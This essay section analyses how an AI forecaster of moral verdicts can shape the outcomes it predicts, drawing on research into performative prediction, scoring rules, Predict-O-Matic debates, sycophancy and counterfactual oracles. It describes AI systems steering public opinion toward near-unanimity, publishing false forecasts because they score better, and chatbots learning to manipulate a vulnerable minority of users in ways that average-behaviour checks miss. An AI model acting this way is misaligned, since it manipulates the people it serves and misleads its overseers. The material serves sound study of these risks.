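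There is always a forecast that stays true once people know it, unless the line showing how people's judgments respond to the forecast jumps downward. The line starts on or above the diagonal, where judgments match the forecast, and ends on or below it. An upward jump can't carry it from above the diagonal to below, so without a downward jump it must meet the diagonal somewhere. If people only ever conform to forecasts, some forecast will therefore stay true, however abruptly they switch sides. The risk comes from people who respond to a high forecast by organizing against it.

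If the line drops past the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome, one end of the drop must be within half the drop's height of the diagonal. The campaign moves acceptance by 20 points, so some forecast misses by at most 10 points.

This helps answer an objection that the cosmologist John Barrow made in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, that Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem was invalid because the theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices. He is right that a person either accepts the treatment or doesn't, so the share of accepters can only change in steps. But in a population of a million, one person changing their mind moves the share by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If people switch at different forecasts, the AI can make a forecast so close to true that no poll could detect the error. Barrow's objection matters in practice only when many people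 switch at the same forecast, as they do when a campaign starts.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He showed that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. His model is about trade, so it does not transfer directly to moral verdicts, but it shows that Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 result depends on a simple setting.

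### Choosing the forecast at random

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can cope with jumps by choosing its forecast partly at random. Game theory, which Morgenstern later helped to found, treats contests like the one between Holmes and Moriarty similarly. A player chooses at random so that the opponent can't predict the choice.

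Perdomo replaces the demand for a fixed point with a weaker one. A forecaster is *calibrated* if its forecasts match outcomes on average, so that events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Perdomo wants forecasts to meet this kind of standard for the outcomes they helped produce.

His example has one yes-or-no outcome, which here can be whether a person accepts the grief treatment. The AI tells each person their chance of accepting it. If the forecast p is 50 percent or lower, the person's real chance is g(p) = p + 0.01. If the forecast is above 50 percent, it is g(p) = p − 0.01. Every forecast is therefore wrong by one percentage point, and the line jumps from above the diagonal to below it at one half.

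The AI could also toss a coin for each person to choose between forecasting 50 percent and 50.1 percent. People who hear 50 percent accept 51 percent of the time, and people who hear 50.1 percent accept 49.1 percent of the time. The two errors cancel, so the average forecast and the average acceptance rate are both 50.05 percent.

Perdomo calls forecasts *performatively multicalibrated* if they pass a chosen list of tests. "Performatively" means that the tests use outcomes that the forecasts have already influenced. Forecasts pass a test if a weighted average of their errors, outcome minus forecast, is close to zero. The weights can depend on the person or the forecast. The simplest test weights everyone equally, and Perdomo says this is the guarantee that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani considered.

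More tests make the standard stricter. Suppose half of the people are bereaved, and the AI forecasts 50 percent for everybody. If 70 percent of the bereaved accept the treatment and 30 percent of the others do, the AI passes the simplest test, because overall acceptance is 50 percent. It fails a test limited to the bereaved, for whom its forecast was 20 points too low. Other tests could cover people over 60, or people who received forecasts above 80 percent.

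If its two forecasts are close enough together, the coin-tossing AI passes every test whose weights change smoothly with the forecast, to within any chosen margin. It fails a test that counts only the people who heard exactly 50 percent, because 51 percent of them accepted. A smooth test gives almost the same weight to forecasts of 50 and 50.1 percent, so it can't separate the errors in the two.

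The same trick is less reassuring when the jump is large. If the AI applied it to the public with the campaign, alternating at random between forecasts of 50 and 50.1 percent over many similar cases, acceptance would average about 50 percent but would be either 60 or 40 percent in each case. The forecasts would be calibrated on average, but a legislature that relied on any one of them would be wrong by about 10 points.

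### Passing every test and explaining nothing

The coin-tossing AI is calibrated, but it gives everyone a chance of about 50 percent, so it cannot distinguish a person who will accept the treatment from one who will reject it. Its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Perdomo measures this with the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection) and the forecast. The table gives the average squared error for several fixed forecasts in his example.

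| Forecast for everyone | Share who then accept | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The random mixture scores about 0.25, and almost no forecast could do worse. The AI would do 25 times better if it told everyone they were certain to accept, or told everyone they were certain to reject. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such a setting must steer the outcome.

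That advice makes sense for some outcomes. A school that predicts which pupils will drop out wants to change what happens. But it is alarming for moral verdicts. The forecasts of 0 and 100 percent score well because they make people nearly unanimous, and therefore easy to predict. An AI graded on accuracy alone could score well by pushing almost everyone to either side of a moral question.

Perdomo's example also depends on an extremely suggestible public, which follows any forecast to within a point. The experiments described earlier give no reason to think that real people are so easily led. But one case is enough to prove his point that a forecast can pass all the tests without being useful. The tests also fail to reveal the forecaster's influence. As he notes, someone looking at the results could believe that the forecaster was simply very good at forecasting and had no effect on the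 data.

### Learning how people respond

Palacio-Vera reports Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that the major difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions". On this view, if the AI can work out privately what people will do, publishing the answer adds no serious problem. Palacio-Vera objects that it does, because to find the fixed point the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. So a correct forecast may exist that no forecaster finds.

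Changing only how much people trust the AI can move the fixed point by several points. The conforming public shifts 5 points for every 10-point change in the forecast, and its fixed point is 30 percent. If people trust the AI half as much and shift only 2.5 points, the fixed point is about 37 percent. An AI that wrongly assumed the higher level of trust would publish 30 percent, and the result would be 35 percent.

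Palacio-Vera's trackers show the dependence on belief even more clearly. If everyone copies what they expect others to do, and everyone believes the forecast, any forecast comes true, even if the forecaster has no idea what people would otherwise have done. If belief is incomplete, the public forecast can be wrong while the forecaster's private one is right. In one of his cases, the forecaster publicly announces seven-eighths but privately predicts seven-sixteenths, because it knows the real figure will be half of what it announces.

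He is more optimistic about groups with a significant share of hermits. In those groups, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe the public one. But this happens because people notice their mistakes and revise their expectations over several rounds until their behavior settles.

Perdomo's method also learns from repeated rounds, without prior knowledge of g. It can use a program called K29, which comes from earlier work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. Before each round, for each possible forecast from 0 to 100 percent, K29 adds up its past errors, usually giving more weight to those from similar forecasts and from people who resemble the present one.

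If the total at 100 percent is zero or positive, the program forecasts 100 percent, and its next error can't be positive because acceptance can't go higher. If the total at 0 percent is zero or negative, it forecasts 0 percent, and its next error can't be negative. In all other cases, the total is positive at 0 percent and negative at 100 percent, so it is zero somewhere in between, and the program forecasts that number. This is the pencil argument again, but the continuous line is now the program's own record of errors, so the public's response doesn't have to be continuous.

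After many rounds, the forecaster keeps all the forecasting rules it has used and picks one at random for each new forecast. Its average error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. By Perdomo's formula for a single test, guaranteeing an error within 5 points with 95 percent confidence takes about 25,000 rounds. This guarantee covers the worst case, so a forecaster might do well much sooner.

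Society will not judge the grief treatment 25,000 times, and once people have read a forecast and argued about it, the AI cannot return them to their earlier state and try another number. Perdomo's theorem assumes that a given forecast always produces the same response, but people who have seen two forecasts fail will probably respond differently to a third.

The AI could instead give each of thousands of people a personal forecast. This is close to Perdomo's setting, in which a person's outcome depends on their own characteristics and the forecast made for them. But, like the experiments that showed forecasts to people one at a time, personal forecasts would miss how people respond to one another's reactions.

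A trial in one town would capture some of those reactions. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what a forecaster can learn from such a sample when both the sample and the wider population react to the forecast. They find that in the worst case, the sample's reaction makes the forecast come true while the population's reaction makes it false. Their example is a navigation company that tests its route predictions on users in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. The company can use the share of test drivers who changed their route to estimate how strongly everyone else will react.

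Rodemann and colleagues also prove that the more people the forecasts influence, the weaker the guarantee about how well the results will carry over. They illustrate this with German employment records, in which predictions of long-term unemployment decide who receives job training. For the grief treatment, a trial would be least informative about people whose verdicts the forecast could easily change, and they are the people for whom it matters most. Rodemann and colleagues assume that responses are continuous, so a national campaign that starts only above some threshold could make the trial even more misleading.

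The AI could also learn from its forecasts about other options. K29 keeps its errors balanced whatever order the cases come in, so an AI that used it to forecast verdicts on thousands of inventions could be calibrated over the whole series, even though people judged each invention only once. That would help someone decide how far to trust the AI in general, but it would be little help in judging the forecast for the grief treatment, because a forecast 20 points too high there could be offset by one 20 points too low for another invention.

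### A true forecast can be far from the baseline verdict

Suppose the AI learns g exactly despite these difficulties and publishes the fixed point, which is 30 percent for the conforming public. The forecast is true, but 40 percent of people would have accepted the treatment without it, so the announcement has led one person in ten to change sides.

The gap between the fixed point and the baseline grows quickly as the response gets stronger. The conforming response can be written as g(p) = 0.40 + s(p − 0.5), where s is the number of points that acceptance moves for each point of the forecast. The fixed point is (0.40 − 0.5s)/(1 − s). If s is 0.2, the fixed point is 37.5 percent, close to the baseline, and if s is 0.5, it is 30 percent. If s is 0.8, it is zero, so the only accurate forecast the AI can publish is that nobody will accept the treatment, although 40 percent would have accepted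 it without a forecast.

The direction of the error depends on which side is initially ahead. With a baseline of 60 percent and s at 0.5, the fixed point is 70 percent, so a forecast that stays true for a conforming public exaggerates the existing majority. For a contrary public, such a forecast is closer to an even split than the baseline is, as in the earlier example, where 40 percent became 43.

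If people ask the AI what the public will think in five years, the right answer is 30 percent, since a forecast of 40 percent would turn out to be false. If they ask what the public would think without the AI's influence, the answer is 40 percent, but nobody can check that with a poll once the AI has published any forecast. An AI graded on whether its forecasts come true therefore has a reason to report 30 percent.

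Like the self-fulfilling forecasts described earlier, the published forecast of 30 percent produces no error that might alert anyone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a forecasting model *stable* if it remains the best one on the data its own forecasts produce. They compare such models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

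## Which forecast would an AI make if several would come true?

For the majority-following public described above, forecasts of about 10, 50 and 90 percent would all come true. If an AI published one of them for the grief treatment, its choice would largely determine whether most people accepted the treatment. That choice depends on how the AI's developers grade and train it, whether or not they have thought about which forecast it would choose.

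### Stable and optimal forecasts

In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the machine-learning term *performative prediction* for predictions that change the data they are scored on. They defined two ways a forecast can be the best available.

A forecast is *performatively stable* if it scores best on the data that it produced itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compared such forecasts to echo chambers. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forecast of how many people will accept the treatment is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

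A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it scores best when each possible forecast is scored against the judgments of people who have read it. To find the optimal forecast, a grader would have to score a forecast of 10 percent against people who have read "10 percent", a forecast of 90 percent against people who have read "90 percent", and so on for every other number.

Stability and optimality don't imply each other, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026). Stability is much easier to check, because one forecast and its result are enough. Checking optimality requires knowing how people would have reacted to forecasts that nobody published.

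Developers can often reach a stable forecast by retraining, which for a single percentage is the step-by-step correction described earlier. With the majority-following public, an AI that starts at 40 percent gets 28 percent acceptance, then 15, then 10, where it stays. An AI that starts at 60 percent gets 72, then 85, and settles at 90. The first guess determines which forecast the AI reaches, even if that guess is only a fraction of a point from 50, and the procedure itself favors neither acceptance nor rejection.

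Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining ends at the same stable forecast from any starting forecast if people respond weakly enough. When the forecast is a single percentage scored by squared error, the response is weak enough if acceptance moves by less than one point for each point the forecast moves. In the conforming public, acceptance moves by half a point, so retraining always leads to a forecast of 30 percent. In the majority-following public, it moves by 2.4 points when the forecast is near the middle, so there can be several stable forecasts.

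Beyond that limit, finding a stable forecast can be very hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the problem becomes PPAD-hard when the response is even slightly too strong and the answer has to be precise enough. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. The difficulty arises for models with many adjustable numbers, such as an AI forecasting thousands of verdicts that affect one another. If the AI forecast only a single percentage, a computer that knew how the public would respond to it could still find the fixed points by trial and error.

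Researchers have not tested most of this theory on real populations. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded how a real population reacts to a range of deployed models. Instead, researchers usually take a real dataset and invent the population's reaction.

### Why accuracy favors near-unanimity

Suppose the developers grade the AI by its squared error on the verdict of a randomly chosen person, as in Perdomo's example of the suggestible public. At a fixed point p, a share p of people accept, and each costs the AI (1 − p)². The rest reject, and each costs it p². The average penalty is

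p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The penalty is about 0.09 for a forecast of 10 percent, 0.25 for 50 percent and 0.09 for 90 percent. All three forecasts come true, but the penalty is almost three times as large at 50 percent. As in Perdomo's example, the AI scores best when people are nearly unanimous, whichever side they are on.

If the developers instead compared each forecast with the percentage in a final poll, all three would have zero error. But developers commonly grade AI systems case by case. For example, they train language models to give a high probability to each word that actually comes next in a text.

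Neither kind of grading takes the baseline verdict into account. Herbert Simon described how this could matter in elections in a 1954 passage that Nuño Sempere (2020) quotes in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*. Under Simon's assumptions about voters, at least one forecast will come true without changing the winner, but others may come true and cause the candidate who would have won to lose. Likewise, if 60 percent of people would have accepted the grief treatment at baseline, forecasts of 90 percent and 10 percent that both come true get the same score, even though the first enlarges the majority and the second reverses it.

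### When the best-scoring forecast is false

The AI can get a slightly lower penalty than any of the three true forecasts would give it. For the majority-following public, the lowest true forecast is 10.1 percent, with a penalty of 0.0909. If the AI publishes 8.9 percent instead, 10.1 percent of people still accept, to the nearest tenth of a point, but the penalty falls to 0.0907.

This happens because the penalty has two parts. One is g(p)(1 − g(p)), which measures how divided people are after reading the forecast. The other is (g(p) − p)², the square of the forecast's error. When the AI lowers its forecast a little below the fixed point, people agree slightly more and the forecast becomes slightly wrong. Squaring a small error makes it tiny, so at first the AI gains more than it loses. The gain and loss balance at 8.9 percent.

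The difference is much larger for the conforming public, whose baseline is 40 percent.

| Public | Forecast that comes true | Penalty | Best-scoring forecast | Acceptance after that forecast | Penalty after that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming | 30% | 0.210 | 0% | 15% | 0.150 |
| Contrary | 43.3% | 0.246 | 45% | 42.5% | 0.245 |
| Majority-following | 10.1% or 89.9% | 0.0909 | 8.9% or 91.1% | 10.1% or 89.9% | 0.0907 |

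With the conforming public, only one forecast would come true, but the AI scores best by falsely announcing that nobody will accept the treatment, which cuts acceptance from 40 percent to 15 percent. With the contrary public, the best-scoring forecast is too high, because a higher forecast lowers acceptance and makes people slightly more united in rejecting the treatment.

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, a way of grading forecasts under which honest reporting scores best, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no such rule guarantees honesty when the forecast does affect the outcome. For every strictly proper rule (one under which only honest reporting gets the best score) and every fixed point between 0 and 100 percent, there is a public for which that is the only fixed point but some other forecast scores better. They also show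 that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people's responses vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is 0 or 100 percent.

The more an AI's forecast influences people, the further it can miss. When forecasts are scored by squared error and there are two possible outcomes, the miss is at most the forecast's distance from 50 percent, multiplied by how many points acceptance moves for each point the forecast moves. If acceptance moves 2 points for every 10, the AI can be wrong by up to 10 points, since a forecast is at most 50 points from 50 percent.

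Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated response functions. The best-scoring forecast had an average error of 0.10, roughly the error of a forecast that is 7 points too high for one outcome and 7 points too low for another. This shows that large errors are easy to produce, but we don't know how common they would be because nobody knows how strongly real people respond to forecasts.

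One of their examples returns to Merton's bank. A newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The example uses an invented response function in which a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would come true if published. With squared error, their formula gives the lowest penalty to an AI that forecasts a run as certain, which makes the chance of a run about 95 percent, although a forecast of 10 percent would have been accurate.

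### Changing the scoring rule

Developers could try a different scoring rule, but a rule that looks harmless can change which verdict the AI promotes. Suppose they use squared error and add one point to the AI's score for each person who accepts the treatment. If the AI cannot influence anyone, this bonus does not affect what it should report, so the rule is still proper. With the conforming public, however, the best-scoring forecast changes from 0 to 100 percent, and acceptance rises to 65 percent. A company that profits when people accept its products might well grade its AI in a similar way.

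Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes and the developers know a limit on the AI's influence, some proper scoring rule keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the developers want. Their rule makes the stakes grow exponentially as the forecast rises, so the AI always loses more from a small misreport than it could gain by shifting the outcome.

The drawback is that accuracy matters far more for some forecasts than for others. Suppose acceptance changes by half a percentage point for each percentage point the forecast changes, and the developers want the AI to be wrong by no more than one percentage point. With an exponential rule, the penalty for a given small mistake would be about 4,000 times as large when two-thirds of people accept as when half do. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the penalty for a given mistake varies enormously under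 every rule with the same guarantee. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well when acceptance is near two-thirds and badly when it is near one-half.

Under the repaired rule, too, the AI prefers some true forecasts to others. It always scores best at the highest or the lowest fixed point. If the stakes increase towards 100 percent, it would publish a forecast of about 90 percent for the majority-following public. That forecast would be honest, but the scoring rule would have determined which verdict the public reached.

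No repair of this kind exists for three or more outcomes. If the AI forecasts how many people will call the treatment "permissible", "wrong" or "permissible only in severe cases", and the developers know only a limit on its influence, some error is unavoidable under any proper scoring rule. When that influence is small, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to it. This result matters more for moral judgments than for a simple bet because moral opinion often divides in more than two ways.

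### How far a small influence can lead

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that a self-confirming forecast can be arbitrarily bad. In his example, a donor has written your charity a check for £1 million but asks you to predict the amount before handing it over. The donor then replaces the check with one for £1 less than you predicted. The only prediction that can come true is £0, so an accurate forecaster gets you nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than you predict, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million.

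If a public always accepted the grief treatment at a rate one percentage point below the forecast, down to a minimum of zero, the only forecast that could come true would be zero. This holds whether 20 percent or 80 percent would have accepted the treatment without a forecast. Small reactions add up because each correction starts from the last forecast, not from what people would have thought without one.

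Armstrong accepts that donors rarely behave this way. Most people's decisions depend on much more than a forecast, and religion, upbringing and experience usually shape their moral verdicts. So the true forecast and the baseline will tend to be close.

He thinks the danger is greater when a forecast suggests a new course of action. Suppose a company makes a yearly profit of $100,000, and its owner asks an AI to forecast next year's. If the AI answers zero, the owner may assume a disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the forecast true. If it answers $10 million, the owner may search for the one project that could earn that much and put everything into it.

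A surprising moral forecast could work the same way. If polls put acceptance of the grief treatment at 40 percent and a trusted AI forecasts 97 percent, a health minister might conclude that the treatment is better than anyone has realized, fund it nationally, and ask every doctor to recommend it. Acceptance could then approach 97 percent because of a campaign that nobody would have considered without the forecast.

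### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) describes a forecasting system whose makers want only accuracy. People vote and trade according to its answers, so it shapes the events it forecasts. One character realizes that the system has a reason to make the world more predictable. A boot stamping on a human face forever, George Orwell's image of tyranny in *1984*, would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". The same incentive favored a forecast of 10 or 90 percent over one of 50, because the penalty was lower.

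The story also describes the opposite incentive. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and those who correctly bet against the consensus make the most money. Anyone who can cause a surprise can therefore profit by betting on it first. An AI rewarded for beating everyone else's forecast might try to overturn moral opinion, whereas one graded on accuracy alone might try to make it uniform.

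Sempere collected real cases that resemble the story. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate election, an unknown organization published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30 percent to 26. On the betting site PredictIt, a contract that paid $1 if Stabenow won fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. A political scientist suspected that the poll's creators mainly wanted to mock the press but also to move the betting. Kid Rock later said he would take a "hard look" at running, so the poll, which was probably fake, may have made his candidacy more likely.

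Other examples are less certain. Sempere thinks confident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 may have kept some of her supporters at home, but offers no direct evidence. A 2014 projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases assumed that nobody would intervene, and helped prompt the international response that prevented those cases. As a forecast, it was self-defeating, and few people would want it to have been accurate.

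### Does an AI steer only if its training rewards it?

None of this shows that an AI would search for the forecast with the best score. John_Maxwell, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, argues in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) that an ordinary machine-learning system would not, because it looks for patterns in data and information about itself is just more data. He compares it to a scientist studying the brain, who gets no special insight into brains from having one.

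He contrasts this with a stock analyst who plans to write that a company's shares will still be too expensive in a month. She realizes that investors would sell after reading her column and make the forecast false, so she looks for one that would stay true after publication. A program that calculates its forecast once, without feeding it back into the calculation, doesn't do this extra search.

In the discussion below the post, Lukas Finnveden replied that the answer depends on where the training data come from. If the developers train the AI on a fixed archive, its forecasts cannot affect the answers, and he agreed that it would probably not learn to steer. But if they let it forecast real events and then adjust it according to what happened, training would favor versions whose forecasts come true, including those whose forecasts caused the outcome. Maxwell answered that this sounded like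 reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and that he had a different design in mind.

The forecast an AI settles on also depends on how it adjusts its forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods lead to fixed points if they treat each result as given and only move the forecast closer to it. Which fixed point the AI reaches then depends on arbitrary factors such as its starting point. A method that tries different forecasts and keeps the one that scores best will instead find the optimal forecast. The possibilities for the majority-following public are as follows.

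| How the developers train the AI | Forecast it tends towards |
|---|---|
| On an archive of verdicts that no forecast has affected | The baseline, which may be false once published |
| On live results, moving the forecast towards each result | 10% or 90%, depending on where it starts |
| On live results, keeping whichever forecast scores best | 9% or 91% |
| The same, with a bonus for each person who accepts | 92% |

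An AI can lock in a verdict even if no one rewards it for steering people. In another comment on Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy gives a model with two outcomes, which here can be a person accepting or rejecting the treatment. People accept 99 percent of the time when the AI predicts that they will, and always reject when it predicts rejection. The AI assumes that its predictions have no effect, learns how often people accept, and predicts acceptance that often. Because people accept slightly less often than it predicts, its predictions drift toward always forecasting rejection.

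If the AI starts by predicting acceptance for half of the people, 49.5 percent accept. It then lowers its estimate and predicts acceptance less often, so fewer people accept. Kosoy argues that it will end up predicting rejection for everyone. People would have followed a prediction of acceptance almost as readily as one of rejection, but a difference of one percentage point is enough to lead to this result.

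Demski describes a similar process in one person, who often asks the AI what they will do and tends to do what it predicts if they can. Following the predictions makes the person's behavior more regular, which makes the predictions more accurate. The person and the AI reach a fixed point together, though neither is searching for one.

Maxwell later described another way an AI without self-awareness could make self-fulfilling forecasts, by modeling a different forecaster. Suppose the AI knows of a second system whose forecasts have always come true and that the health minister always consults. When someone asks how many people will accept the grief treatment, the AI composes a plausible story of the next five years. A story in which the second system forecasts 40 percent but only 28 percent accept would conflict with that system's record. So the AI changes the story until the forecast and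 the result match, whether at 10, 50 or 90 percent, and gives that number as its own answer.

Maxwell was not sure this would happen, because the AI might revise its story in a way that never makes the two agree. The argument does show that hiding an AI's own existence from it would not be a complete protection. A commenter, Bunthut, added that even a crude belief can be enough. If the AI believes that forecasting machines always push people towards acceptance, it will forecast acceptance wherever people consult such a machine, and so help to bring it about.

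### Learners that steer

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested whether learning programs pick up incentives of this kind by accident. In their simplest test, a program plays a game in which a selfish move earns more reward now but reduces the reward in the next round. They trained programs to maximize only the current reward, so the effect on the next round should not have influenced the programs' choices.

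They then added an outer layer of training, which ran several copies of a program side by side and replaced the weaker performers with copies of the stronger ones. With this layer, programs could learn to accept a lower payoff now for a higher one later. Their instruction was still to maximize the current payoff, but the outer layer favored copies whose earlier moves had improved their later situation.

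Developers of a moral forecaster might do the same by hand. If they release several versions and keep the one with the most accurate record after a year, they favor any version that made people easier to predict. This could happen even if they trained each version only on an archive.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see, raise a related problem. A system that tries to maximize engagement over a long period has an incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues used records of past behavior to estimate how a new system would shift preferences, then penalized shifts outside a range they considered safe. The systems could avoid manipulating simulated users and still keep them engaged. But someone has to decide which shifts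 are safe, and when the shifts are in moral judgments, that decision is much of what people disagree about.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) addresses that difficulty by comparing eight ways to define what an AI should aim for when it can change what people want. One could, for example, judge its actions by people's present preferences or by their later ones. Each definition either allowed some undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be useful. An AI told to do whatever people will later approve of would have a reason to introduce the grief treatment if people grew to like it, however they felt at first.

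Language models can also learn to manipulate people if their training rewards approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, and the chatbots learned manipulative tactics to get positive ratings. When only a small minority of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the chatbots learned to use them on that minority and behave normally with everyone else, so a check on average behavior could easily miss the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, as in the recommender study, these results show what training can produce, not how often deployed systems manipulate people.

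### Training on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed what they said even when they were wrong or their plans were harmful. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, tests with small groups of users had looked favorable, but some expert testers felt that something about the model was off.

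This was a large-scale case of the general problem. Users' approval was part of the score, and the model won more approval without giving better answers. This doesn't show that the model planned to change anyone's mind, because a model can be sycophantic just by repeating what a user already thinks.

An AI that agrees with someone can still change their moral judgment. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that leading chatbots endorsed users' actions considerably more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. If developers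 train on those ratings, they reward the answers that changed people's judgments.

This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that Claude's users gave more thumbs-up than average to the conversations most likely to distort their values. That study observed real conversations, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed how a sycophantic answer affects the person receiving it. Neither followed people long enough to show how long such a change lasts.

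Users often ask chatbots for something close to a moral forecast, such as "Would most people think I was wrong?" If the chatbot says most people would take their side, they may become surer of their own verdict and rate the answer highly, even if it is false. *ELEPHANT* (2025), another study by Cheng and colleagues, found that chatbots given the two sides of a moral conflict separately often told each side that it was not in the wrong.

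With the majority-following public, training an AI on accuracy favors forecasts that bring nearly everyone to the same verdict, while training it on approval may favor forecasts that make each person more certain of the verdict they already hold. Acceptance of the grief treatment could then stay at 40 percent in every poll while people on both sides became less willing to reconsider.

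## Can the forecast be kept from influencing the verdict?

An AI graded on accuracy or approval can score better by changing people's verdicts, and even an AI with nothing to gain can change them by accident. Researchers have proposed several remedies, but they designed most of them for other dangers, such as a very capable AI that tricks its users. It is therefore not obvious how well each would work when people judge something the AI itself invented.

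### Sealing the forecast

The simplest remedy is to keep the forecast secret until people have reached their verdict. For example, the AI writes down "70 percent", an outside body keeps the file, and five years later someone compares the forecast with a poll. People can't conform to a number they haven't seen, or campaign against it, so a proper scoring rule works as intended.

Sealing the forecast works only if nobody uses it before the verdict, but the AI made it to decide whether to offer the grief treatment. If people know that the AI offers only what it expects most of them to accept, they can infer when the first clinic opens that the forecast was above 50 percent. They still can't tell whether it was 55 or 95, but people who follow the majority may only care which side is ahead. If the AI withholds the treatment, there will never be a verdict to compare with the sealed forecast.

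Sealed forecasts would be a fair test only if someone who hadn't seen them chose which options to introduce. Someone other than the AI would also have to describe the options, since an AI that has sealed a forecast of 55 percent can choose wording that produces that result. The results would then show how well the AI predicts people it can't influence. That would be useful to know, but the forecast for any one treatment would come too late to help anyone decide about it.

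*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a related problem for an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. If its operators always switch it off before they read its answer, it has no incentive to manipulate them, but it also has no incentive to answer well.

### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

Their solution is the *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows.

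1. People ask a question whose answer they can later measure, such as what share of the public will accept the grief treatment in five years.
2. The oracle answers.
3. A random draw decides, with a small probability, that no human will ever see the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
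5. If there is an erasure, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where S is the scoring rule, F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by reporting the outcome it expects if its answer is erased. Its answer cannot affect that outcome, so the scoring rule again makes honesty the best strategy. The oracle gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because manipulation requires a reader and the oracle gets no reward when someone reads its answer.

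For the conforming public described earlier, the counterfactual oracle would forecast 40 percent acceptance, the baseline verdict. An oracle graded on published forecasts would forecast zero. When people read the 40 percent forecast, acceptance falls to 35 percent, so the published forecast is wrong.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same gap in a simulation. A small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If a prediction was erased, the company earned a fixed profit. If it was published, the company earned 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones.

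The design works only if the event being forecast still happens after an erasure. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, where the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone must actually test the treatment. For moral verdicts, someone would have to introduce the grief treatment without knowing the forecast and wait for people to judge it. Suppose an AI creates 1,000 options and the operators erase 5 percent of its answers. They must then introduce 50 options without seeing the forecasts. If the mix resembles the earlier example, in which people would have accepted 57 of 100 options, most people would reject about 20 of the 50. The operators could erase fewer answers, but the oracle learns only from erasures, and each result here takes five years.

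The resulting verdict also isn't entirely free of the AI's influence. People get used to the treatment once it is introduced, whether or not they have read a forecast, so the oracle learns to predict the verdict they reach after clinics have opened. People may also have read the oracle's published answers about similar inventions, such as last year's forecast for a drug that removes fear. Erasing the forecast for the grief treatment doesn't remove the effect of those answers.

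Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been erased, because the first oracle might predict what will happen once people have read the second one's answer.

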